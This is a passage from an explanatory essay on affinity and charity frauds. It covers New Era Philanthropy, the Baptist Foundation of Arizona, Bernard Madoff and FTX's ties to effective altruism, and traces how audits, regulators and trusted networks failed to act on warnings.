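Spring Arbor's controller did not dispute Meyer's concerns but said that the board had approved the transfer. The board's chairman was not convinced by Meyer but was troubled enough to arrange a visit to Bennett. When the college's first deposit came back doubled, a member of staff waved the cheque in Meyer's face. The college's president told Meyer to keep quiet. Officials at Spring Arbor and other Christian organisations told him, "You're biting the hand that feeds us." He also failed to persuade people at Wheaton College and the Moody Bible Institute, according to Uplook's *Too Good to be True*. By his account, the SEC, the IRS, the accountants' professional institute and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* all brushed him off. He had also approached ECFA, and he remained critical of it.

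Other organisations took part despite their advisers' doubts. The Coalition for Christian Colleges and Universities asked its lawyers and auditors about the programme, and they called it unusual and would not say it was sound. The coalition still deposited $350,000. Its president, Robert Andringa, also knew that New Era forbade participants to use its name when raising funds.

Biola University, a Christian university in California, had similar doubts because New Era could not produce acceptable audited accounts. Biola put its money in escrow instead of handing it to Bennett, which let it show interest in the match without giving up control of the money.

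### The collapse

Meyer kept writing and telephoning, and eventually Steve Stecklow, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, listened. Meyer's complaints to the SEC also led it to question Prudential. At the end of April 1995 Prudential demanded the names of the anonymous donors. Bennett supplied a list of about 150 philanthropists, none of whom had ever matched a gift. Prudential called in its loan, and on May 13 Bennett told his staff that he had betrayed them. Two days later the *Journal* published its first story and New Era filed for bankruptcy.

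Bennett pleaded no contest to 82 counts of fraud and related crimes, which allowed the court to convict him without an admission of guilt. In September 1997 a judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the sentence. Bennett said he had been delusional and had not meant to defraud anyone. Simon, who asked the judge for leniency, also thought he was mentally ill rather than dishonest. Meyer believes that New Era was a Ponzi scheme from the beginning, and his view is supported by the fact that there was no donor in 1989.

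Reports of the case give very different sums, mostly because they measure different things:

| Sum | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $354 million | All the money New Era took in | Third Circuit |
| $551 million | What New Era said it owed when it went bankrupt, against assets of $80 million | Christianity Today |
| $135 million | Victims' losses when the fraud came to light | Third Circuit |
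| At least $8 million | What Bennett took for himself and his companies | Christianity Today |

The $551 million includes doubled money that never existed. New Era listed a debt of $11 million to Young Life, a Christian youth organisation that said it had deposited only $2.5 million of its own. The Spokesman-Review's *Whitworth Victim Of Ailing Fund-Raiser* reports that Whitworth College in Washington state was owed $3.5 million, but had already received slightly more than that from New Era and had lost nothing. The $135 million is the loss before the recovery began, although Smith describes it as money that never returned to its owners.

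### Getting the money back

Bennett had passed most of the missing money on to other charities, so much of it could be recovered if the charities that had gained paid it back, but few did at first. A court-appointed trustee asked for the return of $174 million in grants, but only about $2 million had come in by January 1996, according to *Nonprofits in Fund-Raising Hoax Asked To Return Grants* (Sommerfeld, 1996).

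ECFA organised a group called United Response to New Era, which brought winners and losers together and drafted a settlement. The winners would return at least 65% of their gains, or less in cases of hardship, for a total of $39 million. The court approved the settlement in August 1996. ECFA's chairman told the Los Angeles Times (*Unusual Settlement in Charity Debacle*) that creditors in a bankruptcy usually get back 10 or 15 cents on the dollar, while New Era's could expect as much as 65. Prudential then agreed to pay $18 million to settle claims against it, and ECFA raised its forecast of what creditors would recover to between 85 and 90%.

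The NonProfit Times, citing officials familiar with the settlement, reports that charities eventually recovered more than 90% of their losses. Meyer calls the 90% figure "completely wrong" and says ECFA deserves no credit for the return of stolen property because the law required it. The bankruptcy court had recovered more than 60% by the autumn of 1997 and was still pursuing the rest, so a final 90% is plausible, though the people vouching for it had reason to want the settlement to look good.

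Some charities that had lost money thought the terms unfair. Crista Ministries, whose relief agency had sent New Era $2 million and received nothing, objected in Christianity Today's *New Era Bankruptcy Case Moves Toward Resolution* that the plan favoured those who had gained. Crista asked whether a ministry should support itself with money taken from others by fraud, a question that charities funded by FTX would later face. Nelson replied that the charities with gains had not stolen the money or known that anyone had, and that many had already spent it. He added that if New Era had failed a week earlier or later, some of the winners and losers would have changed places.

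## The Baptist Foundation of Arizona: fraud behind clean audits

Unlike New Era, the Baptist Foundation of Arizona had acceptable audited accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, gave it a clean opinion every year from 1984 to 1997, stating without reservations that its accounts were fair. But from 1989 the foundation's managers were hiding large losses on property. When it went bankrupt in 1999, thousands of investors, most of them elderly, found that much of their savings was gone.

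### Retirement savings sold in church

The Arizona Southern Baptist Convention, an association of churches, set up the foundation in 1948 to raise money for Baptist causes. In the early 1980s William Crotts, a lawyer, succeeded his father as president, and the foundation began borrowing heavily from church members to invest in Arizona property. *Lessons from the Baptist Foundation Fraud* (Mohrweis, 2003) reports that its sales of retirement investments rose from $7.2 million in 1984 to $211 million in 1985.

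Christianity Today's *Investor Fury* reports that many of the foundation's sales representatives were pastors or former pastors. They offered returns several percentage points higher than an insured bank deposit and said the profits would support churches, children and the elderly. In CBS News' *Taken On Faith*, Charles Phillips, who invested $120,000 with his wife, explained why he trusted the foundation: "a real Christian doesn't steal your money."

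The foundation also boasted that no investor had ever lost a penny. That seems to have been true until 1999, because it kept paying interest long after it could afford to. *The Moneychangers*, the first article in an investigation of the foundation by the local weekly Phoenix New Times, reports that investors renewed 94% of their loans at maturity. The foundation therefore seldom had to repay anyone in full.

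### Turning a loss into an asset

Arizona property prices collapsed in 1989. The foundation should have reported that its land had lost value, but it had to meet federal requirements for looking after retirement accounts, and the Convention expected it to support itself. So its managers sold the land, at the value shown in the accounts, to companies run by former board members and other insiders. These companies paid mostly with notes (written promises to pay later), which the foundation counted as assets. Harold Friend, a former board member who pleaded guilty to a related crime, admitted inflating the accounts from 1989, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Fact Sheet on Baptist Foundation of Arizona Criminal Case*.

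An example with invented figures shows how this hides a loss. The foundation borrows $9 million from savers, adds $1 million of its own and buys land for $10 million. The land then falls in value to $4 million. Honest accounts would show a $6 million loss, and the foundation would own $5 million less than it owed. Instead, the foundation sells the land to an insider's company for a $10 million note. The note replaces the land in the accounts, and no loss appears.

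The company has no income, so it cannot pay interest on the note. The foundation borrows another $0.9 million from new savers and lends it to the company, which returns it as interest. The foundation reports $0.9 million of income and uses the cash to pay interest to earlier savers.

| Stage | Published accounts (assets minus debts) | Real position (land minus debts to savers) |
|---|---|---|
| Land bought for $10 million | 10 − 9 = $1 million | 10 − 9 = $1 million |
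| Price falls, insider's company "buys" the land | 10 − 9 = $1 million | 4 − 9 = −$5 million |
| One year later | 10.9 − 9.9 = $1 million | 4 − 9.9 = −$5.9 million |

The published accounts look equally healthy at every stage, while the real shortfall grows each year because the new savers are owed interest too. The managers may have hoped that rising land prices would rescue them. Prices did recover, but Mohrweis writes that by the mid-1990s only new investors' money was keeping the foundation going, which made it a Ponzi scheme.

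The largest insider company was ALO, which belonged to a former director, Jalma Hunsinger. He also headed New Church Ventures, a nonprofit that raised money from savers, supposedly to start churches. Neither had any employees, and the foundation ran both for a fee. By 1997 ALO's debts exceeded its assets by $138.9 million. It owed the foundation $70.3 million and New Church Ventures $173.6 million, so some of the money raised for new churches had paid for old land deals.

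Some of the deals also created profits on paper. According to Good Faith Media, a tract of empty land in New Mexico passed between several of the companies at $1.6 million at the end of 1995, and one of them sold it to Friend for $3.2 million. *The Moneychangers* describes what seems to be the same sale and reports that Friend paid only $800,000 in cash. That month the foundation paid him $793,000 for shares in one of his companies. The newspaper could not tell whether the two payments were connected, but together they left him $7,000 out of pocket.

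### Warnings from inside

In 1996 five employees resigned over these deals, and three of them put their reasons in writing. Phoenix New Times' *Poring a Foundation* quotes from their letters and memos:

- **Kyle Tresch**, a staff lawyer, left in April. He wrote that moving bad assets into companies that nobody audited had been "actionable fraud" from the first transfer nearly ten years earlier.
- **Richard Polley**, an accountant, left in August. He had objected to the sale of $7.3 million of bad loans to a company with no assets, which made the down payment with $2.2 million of other people's retirement savings.
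- **Michael Maxson**, another accountant, left in November. His lawyers were encouraging him to go to the authorities, but he told Crotts that he had held back because the foundation was religious and because investors might suffer.

Maxson's reluctance resembles that of Wally Erickson, who knew about John Bennett's false reports and warned nobody, though Maxson did urge Crotts to report himself.

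After Tresch's letter and the accountants' complaints, Crotts told the full board about the loans to ALO in a closed meeting. One member recalled that the board "wasn't too upset". The board ordered Crotts to work with a committee on future investments. The chairman, a pastor named Berry Norwood, later said that the board had seen the letters and that the writers lacked the information to judge the deals. Three former directors told the newspaper that members who questioned unusual deals were not invited back.

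### Warnings to the auditor

In February 1997 Karen Paetz, one of the accountants who had resigned, had lunch with Ann McGrath, who managed Andersen's audit of the foundation. Paetz had prepared the accounts of ALO and New Church Ventures. According to Mohrweis, she told McGrath that companies owing the foundation large sums were insolvent and could not repay them.

Andersen gave a different account of the lunch. In a letter quoted in Phoenix New Times' *Legerdemain Man?*, it said that Paetz had seemed confused and had read out a resignation letter that quoted the Bible but gave no specifics. State regulators alleged that she had given McGrath a detailed road map of the fraud. According to Phoenix New Times' *Half-Baked Bean Counters*, they said that Andersen then asked the foundation for more documents and did nothing further when it refused. If so, Paetz had been specific enough for Andersen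 to know that it needed to see more, and the foundation's refusal to show the accounts of its biggest debtors was a reason not to sign the clean opinion that Andersen went on to give.

The auditors could have learned that ALO was insolvent without the foundation's permission, because ALO filed public accounts every year with the Arizona Corporation Commission, a state regulator. The 1996 accounts showed that ALO's debts exceeded its assets by about $116 million, and ALO had been losing more than $20 million a year.

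Dee Griebel, a financial adviser in the Phoenix area, found these accounts in 1998 while looking into the foundation for a worried client. She told CBS News that it took her an afternoon. The foundation's own statements showed that its assets barely exceeded its debts and that one of its biggest assets was a loan to ALO, so she looked up ALO. She left blunt messages at Andersen's Chicago headquarters and Phoenix office telling the firm to withdraw its opinion, but nobody called her back.

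By then the allegations were public. Phoenix New Times had spent six months searching public records, and in March 1998 it sent the foundation written questions. In its reply, printed in the paper's *The Foundation Speaks*, the foundation pointed out that Andersen had audited it for 14 years and said of the auditors, "They know where it is invested and with whom it is invested."

The newspaper published its first two articles on April 16 and 23. The foundation had answered the reporters by citing its auditor, Andersen. Andersen went through the allegations and asked the foundation's managers whether they were true. They said no, and on April 27 Andersen signed a clean opinion on the 1997 accounts. Andersen later said that it had investigated the allegations and found the managers' explanations reasonable. Regulators alleged that it had taken the word of Thomas Grabinski, the foundation's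 top lawyer, although the articles implicated him.

### What the audits were worth

An auditor is supposed to be an independent check, but the foundation chose and paid Andersen and supplied most of its information. The payment gave Andersen a conflict of interest, as it does for all auditors whose clients pay them and for outside evaluators whom AI companies pay to test their claims. No source shows that the fee influenced Andersen's opinions. Andersen's reliance on managers' word is better documented, and it would have spoiled the audit even if somebody else had paid. American auditing standards later put more emphasis on scepticism about managers' honesty.

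An audit like this can be worse than none, because it can lead people to invest more than they would if they knew that nobody had checked. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that a foundation is insolvent, and that auditors give clean opinions to 95% of sound organisations but only 10% of insolvent ones. A clean opinion should then reduce his estimate to about 1.2%. But if the auditors take managers at their word and pass 90% of insolvent organisations, the true figure is still about 9.5%, roughly eight times what he thinks.

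Some investors did reason this way. Ed and Janyce Dawson picked up a brochure in church in 1990, heard at a sales meeting that Andersen audited the foundation every year, and invested immediately. They thought neither their church nor Andersen would deceive them, and eventually put in $340,000. In response to investors' complaints, Andersen said that the foundation's offering documents did not mention Andersen and that it had never let the foundation use its name to sell investments. Other investors, such as the Phillipses, relied mainly on the foundation's religion and might have invested without any audit.

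The audits may have done more damage by reassuring regulators. Arizona exempted the foundation from its securities laws because it was religious, and Phoenix New Times' *Accountants Down* suggests that years of clean audits gave state agencies another reason not to worry. Betty Ordorica, who distrusted the salesmen, asked the attorney general's office, the Corporation Commission and the Better Business Bureau about the foundation in the mid-1990s. None had anything bad to say, and her husband invested about $130,000. As with Wincapita, people found the authorities' silence reassuring because they assumed the authorities had investigated.

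But a reader who studied the figures in the audited statements could find the fraud, even though Andersen's opinions misled anyone who read nothing else. Griebel started from the loan to ALO listed in the statements, and the reporters identified the insiders partly by matching the figures with public records. According to former directors, Andersen also insisted on full disclosure of the insider loans in 1996, after auditing the foundation for 13 years.

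Andersen's lawyer, Ed Novak, told CBS News that ordinary audits are not designed to detect a well-orchestrated fraud and that no auditor would have uncovered this one. His point about ordinary audits is fair, since managers can forge documents and lie consistently, but his claim about this fraud is hard to accept because the most important evidence was in a public file and a former employee had told the auditors which companies to look at.

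### Collapse and compensation

The state began investigating after the newspaper articles. Crotts told supporters that the foundation was under attack from Satan, and it kept selling securities. In August 1999 the Corporation Commission ordered the foundation to stop, and in November it filed for bankruptcy. The attorney general's office counted about 11,000 investors, who were owed more than $550 million. Phoenix New Times reported 13,000 investors owed $590 million, plus $50 million owed to other creditors, which is why some reports put the collapse at $640 million. The 13,000 figure comes from the commission, which counted everyone who had bought the foundation's securities, so it may include people who had already withdrawn their money.

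A jury convicted Crotts and Grabinski of fraud in 2006, and a judge sentenced Crotts to eight years in prison and Grabinski to six. The Arizona Attorney General's Office acknowledged in *Terry Goddard Applauds Verdicts in Baptist Foundation Trial* (2006) that neither had profited personally from the investors' losses. The judge believed they had been trying to help Baptist charities, according to the Arizona Daily Star. An investor who looked for signs of greed in the two men might well have found none.

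Andersen agreed in March 2002 to pay $217 million to settle the lawsuits, without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The deal collapsed when an insurer Andersen controlled refused to pay (Insurance Journal, 2002), and the firm agreed to the same sum again in May, on the sixth day of the trial. McGrath and Jay Ozer, the partner in charge of the audits, gave up their accounting licences, and a third accountant kept his on condition that the state monitored his work for two years. Andersen complained that state agencies, the foundation's lawyers and the Convention had also received warnings but had neither acted adequately nor told the firm, according to Baptist Press' *$217M Ariz. foundation settlement announced with Arthur Andersen*.

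Investors had recovered $406 million by 2009, roughly 70% of what they were owed, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Baptist Foundation Convictions* (Arizona Attorney General's Office, 2009). The trust set up to repay them had expected about $185 million from Andersen after legal costs. The audits eventually gave investors some protection, because investors could sue the rich firm that had done them.

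## Bernard Madoff: fraud through ethnic and professional networks

The Baptist Foundation's investors took comfort from regulators who had never examined it closely. Bernard Madoff's investors seemed to have much better grounds for comfort, because the SEC had examined or investigated his money-management business five times. Madoff ran a well-known stockbroking firm in New York and, inside it, a Ponzi scheme that went back at least to the 1980s. Federal agents arrested him in December 2008. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

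His customers' last statements totaled about $64.9 billion, most of it fictitious profit. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) point out in *Trust Busting* that later estimates of the loss ran from $10 billion to $17 billion, and that about half of the clients probably lost nothing.

### A real business and a fake one

One part of Madoff's firm was a real market-maker, which stood ready to buy and sell shares at quoted prices and earned the difference between them. The other part took customers' money to invest but never bought them any shares. Madoff had chaired Nasdaq, the electronic stock market, and had served on SEC advisory committees, so people in finance had good reason to think he knew how to trade. They could see his firm trading every day, but they couldn't see that none of those trades were for his investment customers.

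Jewish families and charities knew Madoff as a donor and a fellow trustee. Hadassah, the Elie Wiesel Foundation and Yeshiva University were among the organisations that lost money, and the Chais Family Foundation, which paid for educational projects in Israel, had to close. SAR Academy, a Modern Orthodox school in New York, had an endowment of about $3.7 million, of which $1.3 million ended up with Madoff.

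The two networks overlapped because many New York financiers sat on the boards of Jewish schools and charities. These financiers could vouch for Madoff both as a good member of the community and as a good trader. Other board members could probably judge his standing in the community for themselves, but few could judge his trading.

### Feeder funds

Many of Madoff's victims had never dealt with him but had invested in feeder funds, which collect money from investors and pass some or all of it to another manager. Nevada Appeal's *Fund manager hit with civil charge in Madoff fraud* reports that Fairfield Greenwich, the largest, had a $7.2 billion account with Madoff. Financier J. Ezra Merkin's Ascot Partners had $1.7 billion, including money from New York University, Tufts and Bard College. Feeder funds spread the fraud to institutions with no particular tie to Madoff's community.

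A feeder fund's investors pay its manager to choose where their money goes. Irving Picard, the court-appointed trustee who recovers money for Madoff's victims, alleged in the *Third Amended Complaint* (2013) that Merkin took or claimed at least $194 million in fees on Ascot's money between 1993 and 2008. That is about $12 million a year for a fund that placed almost everything with Madoff.

A manager in that position gains little by investigating. His fee stays the same if he finds nothing wrong, but if he finds a fraud, he loses the fee and has to tell his clients where he sent their savings. Having his own money invested should make him more careful, and Merkin told investors that he had suffered large personal losses. But Wincapita's inviters had also invested their own money and still did not ask for trading records.

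Feeder funds also hid Madoff from people who would have avoided him. Several investors told the Jewish news agency JTA that they were wary of Madoff but trusted Merkin completely, and did not know that Merkin was giving their money to Madoff. An official of a Jewish institution said, "We thought we were investing in Ezra." One investor said he had asked Merkin whether Ascot's money went to Madoff, and Merkin had told him it did not.

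New York's attorney general sued Merkin in April 2009. According to CBS News' *Fund Manager Tied To Madoff Faces Charges*, the suit accused him of passing $2.4 billion to Madoff while telling most clients that he was investing it himself, and of collecting $470 million in fees and bonuses over the years. The attorney general did not allege that Merkin knew about the Ponzi scheme, and Merkin's lawyers called the suit "hasty and ill-conceived", according to JTA. Merkin agreed in 2012 to pay $410 million to settle the civil charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff middleman J. Ezra Merkin to pay $410 million in settlement* (2012). Picard alleged in a lawsuit that Merkin had actively helped the fraud. Massachusetts accused Fairfield Greenwich of failing to disclose its own internal doubts about Madoff, and the firm called itself an innocent victim.

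### Two charities, one investment chairman

Madoff and Merkin were both among Yeshiva University's approximately 40 trustees. Merkin also chaired the committee that oversaw the university's investments, and the university had money in his own fund. This was a conflict of interest, since he earned fees on an investment that his committee was supposed to judge. In The NonProfit Times' *Madoff Fraud Sparks Investigations, Policy Revisions*, the head of BoardSource, which advises charities on governance, called investing a charity's money in board members' firms "questionable at best."

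Some Yeshiva trustees had complained about this without suspecting fraud. JTA's sources said they raised the general problem of conflicts at meetings, but veteran members resisted because they respected Merkin and he seemed to make the university a lot of money. One person described him as "the Golden Boy controlling the Golden Goose." The Jerusalem Post's *Spotlight turns on Merkin in Madoff scheme* cites a board member who said several trustees and the university's president had long been unhappy with how he ran the endowment. The board had discussed stricter rules for more than a year and planned to introduce them in 2009.

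Other trustees were in a poor position to object. Private foundations tied to at least seven of them had money with Madoff or in Ascot, according to a Bloomberg report quoted on the blog Health Care Renewal.

Yeshiva first estimated its loss at $110 million, the value on Ascot's last statement and about 8% of the endowment. It later told JTA that it had invested only $14.5 million more than it had withdrawn. The other $95 million or so was fictitious profit reported by Madoff. Merkin resigned, and the university hired a law firm to review its conflict-of-interest policies.

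Merkin also chaired the investment committee of UJA-Federation of New York, a large Jewish charity, which had no money in Ascot or with Madoff. One reason, according to JTA, was a rule that barred committee members from managing the charity's funds. Some board members complained that they were missing a solid investment. Merkin held the same post at Yeshiva, which makes the comparison unusually clean, although the two charities may have differed in other ways and much of the evidence comes from anonymous insiders. Still, UJA-Federation's rule worked without requiring anyone to doubt Merkin, which people at Yeshiva found hard to do.

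### Why the returns were impossible

From the 1990s, Madoff claimed to use a strategy called "split-strike conversion". He said he bought a basket of shares that followed the S&P 100, an index of 100 large American companies. To limit losses, he said he bought put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price. He also said he sold call options, which limited his gains by giving someone else the right to buy at a fixed price. The money from the calls would roughly pay for the puts.

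Suppose the options take effect 3% below and 3% above the starting price, and ignore fees. The results for one month would be:

| Change in the market | Shares alone | Shares with both options |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% | −10% | −3% |
| Falls 2% | −2% | −2% |
| Rises 2% | +2% | +2% |
| Rises 10% | +10% | +3% |

The options protect against a crash, but the investor still loses money in a mildly bad month. Madoff reported steady gains year after year. To do this with the strategy, he would have had to sell the shares before almost every fall. He did claim to time his trades and to move the money into government securities in between, but nobody else could repeat his results with the same strategy. In a 2003 complaint to the SEC, a hedge fund manager pointed out that Madoff's returns had shown no correlation with the share market in over ten years, although the strategy consisted mostly of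 owning shares.

The options were a bigger problem. One S&P 100 option covers $100 times the index, which was roughly 650 in early 2008, so each option protected about $65,000 of shares. Madoff told the SEC that January that he managed $17.1 billion. To protect all of it, he would have had to buy about 263,000 puts and sell as many calls each time he entered the market. His customers' statements showed far more than $17.1 billion, so he would have needed even more options.

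Harry Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst who knew the options market, saw that Madoff's numbers did not make sense. He wrote to the SEC in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. In the last submission, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", he listed about 30 red flags, including the smooth returns and the unrealistic volume of options, and judged it "highly likely" that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme.

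Madoff could have answered that he traded options privately with banks. Employees of another investment firm had already considered this while reviewing their firm's investment with Madoff, and SEC examiners came across their e-mails in 2004. One employee reasoned that Madoff could not be trading on an exchange, because the exchanges did not have enough volume, or privately, because no plausible counterparty would take the other side of trades that size. Like Albert Meyer in the New Era case, Markopolos and these employees did not need access to the fraudster's books to find reasons for doubt.

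### What the SEC did with the warnings

After Madoff confessed, the SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, investigated his own agency. His office interviewed 122 people and searched about 3.7 million e-mails. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) reports that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and knew of two sceptical articles from 2001. The agency had responded with two investigations and three examinations but never confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

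Staff came close several times:

| When | Who had the evidence | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The Depository Trust Company (DTC), which records who holds American shares | Got DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| 2004–05, first examination | NASD, the brokers' own regulator | Drafted a letter asking for trading data and never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
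| 2004–05, parallel examination | A firm that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that there had been no activity in the period; an assistant director did not follow it up or tell the examiners |
| 2006 investigation | NASD | Learned that Madoff held no options on the date in question, and took no further steps |
| 2006 investigation | The European firms that supposedly traded options with him | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

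The simplest check was to ask DTC what Madoff's account held. If he had owned billions of dollars of stock in large American companies, DTC's records would have shown it, whatever he told investigators. In 2006 he gave them his account number and expected them to call DTC on Monday morning. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later told Kotz's office, according to the ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*. The investigators never asked DTC, which Kotz called "perhaps the most egregious failure" of the investigation, as Benefits Canada reports. Picard later found no record at DTC of any trade under the strategy.

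The staff mostly asked Madoff about the problems they noticed and accepted his answers, even implausible ones. Both examination teams concentrated on front-running, in which a broker trades for himself just before placing his customers' orders. That was a reasonable suspicion about a market-maker with strangely good results, but pursuing it meant assuming that the trades and profits were real. The two teams, from different offices, ran nearly identical examinations, and neither knew about the other's until Madoff mentioned it.

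The 1992 case shows that repayment can mislead regulators as well as investors. The SEC suspected that one of Madoff's associates was running a Ponzi scheme, found that all the money had gone to Madoff, and made sure that the associate's customers got it back. Staff do not seem to have considered that Madoff might have repaid them with other clients' money.

Personal dislike also played a part. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that a branch chief took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and refused to take the thick file he offered. Staff in the 2006 investigation declined further evidence from him and focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser.

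Kotz found no evidence of corruption. An SEC official who had worked on examinations had a relationship with Madoff's niece and eventually married her, but Kotz concluded that this had not influenced the work and that senior officials had not interfered. He also considered whether Madoff's reputation and contacts at the SEC swayed its decisions. The failures he listed in his testimony were inexperienced staff, narrow plans and questions that nobody followed up. Madoff's standing may have made his answers easier to believe, but the testimony does not establish how much it mattered.

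When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had already examined him. This was true, but they had no easy way to learn that the examiners had never checked whether he traded.

### Investors who stayed away

Some private firms did better than the SEC, even though they had no power to demand documents. Kotz found that numerous firms had done basic checks and decided that investing with Madoff was unwise because of the same red flags that the SEC had dismissed. Many did not believe that a common and fairly simple strategy could earn the returns he reported. Others were suspicious because they could find nobody who had traded options with him.

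Madoff's firm also held the customers' assets, made the trades and kept the accounts. In *Madoff fraud puts focus on due diligence*, a London banker calls this "a big red flag", because no outside firm could notice if the assets were missing. Picard describes the firm's auditor as a three-person practice in the New York suburbs, whose staff included an assistant and a semi-retired accountant in Florida. The practice's owner pleaded guilty to filing false audit reports.

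An investor could have learned about the auditor and the missing outside custodian without understanding options. But firms that stayed away have more reason to talk about it afterwards than firms that looked carefully and still invested, so we cannot tell from their accounts how reliably such checks worked. Large professional investors lost money too. The British fund company Man Group reported an exposure of $360 million.

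Most of the sceptics protected their own clients but did not report their doubts to the SEC. Exceptions included the hedge fund manager who wrote to the agency in 2003 and an anonymous informant who wrote in 2005 after withdrawing more than $5 million. A charity that relied on a trustee's word was unlikely to hear that experts elsewhere in the industry had already turned Madoff down.

### What the collapse did to trust

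Gurun and colleagues studied how the fraud affected people who had not lost money in it. They took the list of Madoff's clients from the bankruptcy court, removed companies and foreign addresses, and counted the victims in each area. They compared how much money investment advisers managed before and after the arrest, in areas with many victims and areas with few. They left out advisers who had invested with Madoff, because their clients had lost money directly. The sample covered 3,951 advisers from 2006 to 2010, excluding 2008.

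If an adviser's clients lived in states with one standard deviation more victims per person, the money it managed fell by 4.9% relative to other advisers. The main estimate of withdrawals across the industry is $363 billion, more than twenty times what the direct victims lost. Other models give $318 billion to $430 billion, but the standard error of the main estimate implies a wider range of about $80 billion to $640 billion. Even the bottom of that range is several times the direct losses, so most of the money must have come from people whom Madoff had not robbed.

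Some of the money withdrawn from advisers went into banks. Deposits grew about 4% more in postcodes with at least one victim than in similar postcodes without one. The difference was roughly $97 billion in total, which would account for about 27% of the withdrawals. The effect on deposits disappeared about ten miles from the nearest victim. Withdrawals from advisers were concentrated in states that had both many victims and a large Jewish population. The researchers conclude that distrust spread mainly through people who knew one another, since news coverage would have reached further, but they could not observe people's conversations.

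Madoff's arrest came in the middle of a financial crisis, and his clients, who were older and richer than average, might have moved to safer investments anyway. Gurun and colleagues got similar results when they compared areas with similar wealth, age and religious make-up. They also found no comparable withdrawals from the same areas in other years before 2009, including those after the technology crash of 2000. These tests make the crisis an unlikely explanation for the withdrawals, though they cannot exclude some unmeasured difference between the places.

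The fraud hurt honest firms. An adviser with more exposed clients (again by one standard deviation) was 44% more likely to go out of business in 2009 or 2010, although the baseline risk was only 2.7%. The withdrawals had not reversed four years after the arrest.

Clients were much more loyal to advisers who also helped them plan their finances, a service that removed about three-quarters of the effect. The researchers see this as a sign that closer relationships build trust. But an adviser with custody of clients' money can steal it much more easily, and Madoff's fraud depended on having custody. Clients still did not withdraw significantly more from advisers with custody than from those without, and the researchers suggest that they may not understand why custody matters. The SEC tightened its custody rules after the fraud, but clients seem to have kept judging their advisers mainly by the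 relationship.

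## FTX: how effective altruism handled warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges until it collapsed in November 2022, and was probably effective altruism's second-largest funder. Almost nobody in the movement could have inspected FTX's books. But some of the movement's leaders had known him for years, and several of his former colleagues had told them in 2018 that he was dishonest.

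### How FTX lost its customers' money

An exchange like FTX holds its customers' dollars and coins while they trade. Bankman-Fried also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm he had started in 2017. If ordinary customers borrowed to trade and lost too much, FTX's software sold their holdings before they could owe FTX money. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX and pleaded guilty, testified that the software exempted Alameda. Alameda's balance could fall below zero, to a limit of $65 billion. It could therefore withdraw far more than it had deposited, and the difference came from other customers' deposits. For a time, customers also wired their dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled.

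On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, which showed that much of its apparent wealth was FTT, a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX couldn't pay, and it filed for bankruptcy on November 11. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

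The appeals court ruled against Bankman-Fried in June 2026. He had argued that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that customers would eventually get their money back. The court answered that he defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the government's reply was due on November 16. He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon (The Straits Times, *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon*, 2026). He maintains that he is innocent and that FTX suffered something like a bank run.

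Customers have received 105% of their approved claims, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). But the bankruptcy court valued their coins at the prices of November 11, 2022, when a bitcoin cost about $17,000. A customer who had one bitcoin on FTX therefore got back roughly $18,000, although the price of a bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024.

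### Recruit, employer and donor

Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2013 when he met Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do the most good by taking a highly paid job and giving the money away, which the movement calls "earning to give". Bankman-Fried went to work for Jane Street, a trading firm. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded, put him on its homepage as an example while he was still a first-year trader.

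Bankman-Fried left Jane Street in 2017 and started Alameda that autumn with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's main institution. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* gives the most detailed account of what followed. Almost all the early employees were effective altruists, and the founders planned to donate half the profits. Luke Ding, a former currency trader who gave to the movement, invested $6 million. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who is now a major funder of AI safety, lent Alameda cryptocurrency worth $110 million. TIME's sources thought that Alameda would otherwise have needed months to raise a similar sum and would never have got such favourable terms.

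So Alameda began much like an affinity scheme, with people trusting it because of a shared cause rather than a trading record and audited accounts. But there is no finding that it was a fraud in its first months, and FTX's later victims, more than a million people, were mostly outside effective altruism. The movement had supplied the staff, the early capital and some of the reputation, and it received some of the proceeds.

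In 2022 Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher and a trustee of the movement's main charity, ran it, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. It gave away more than $160 million in less than nine months. TIME counted about $33 million for organisations connected to MacAskill, roughly a fifth of the total:

- $17.9 million went to Longview Philanthropy, where he sat on the advisory board.
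- $13.9 million went to CEA.
- $1.2 million went to the Global Priorities Institute, whose advisory board he chaired.

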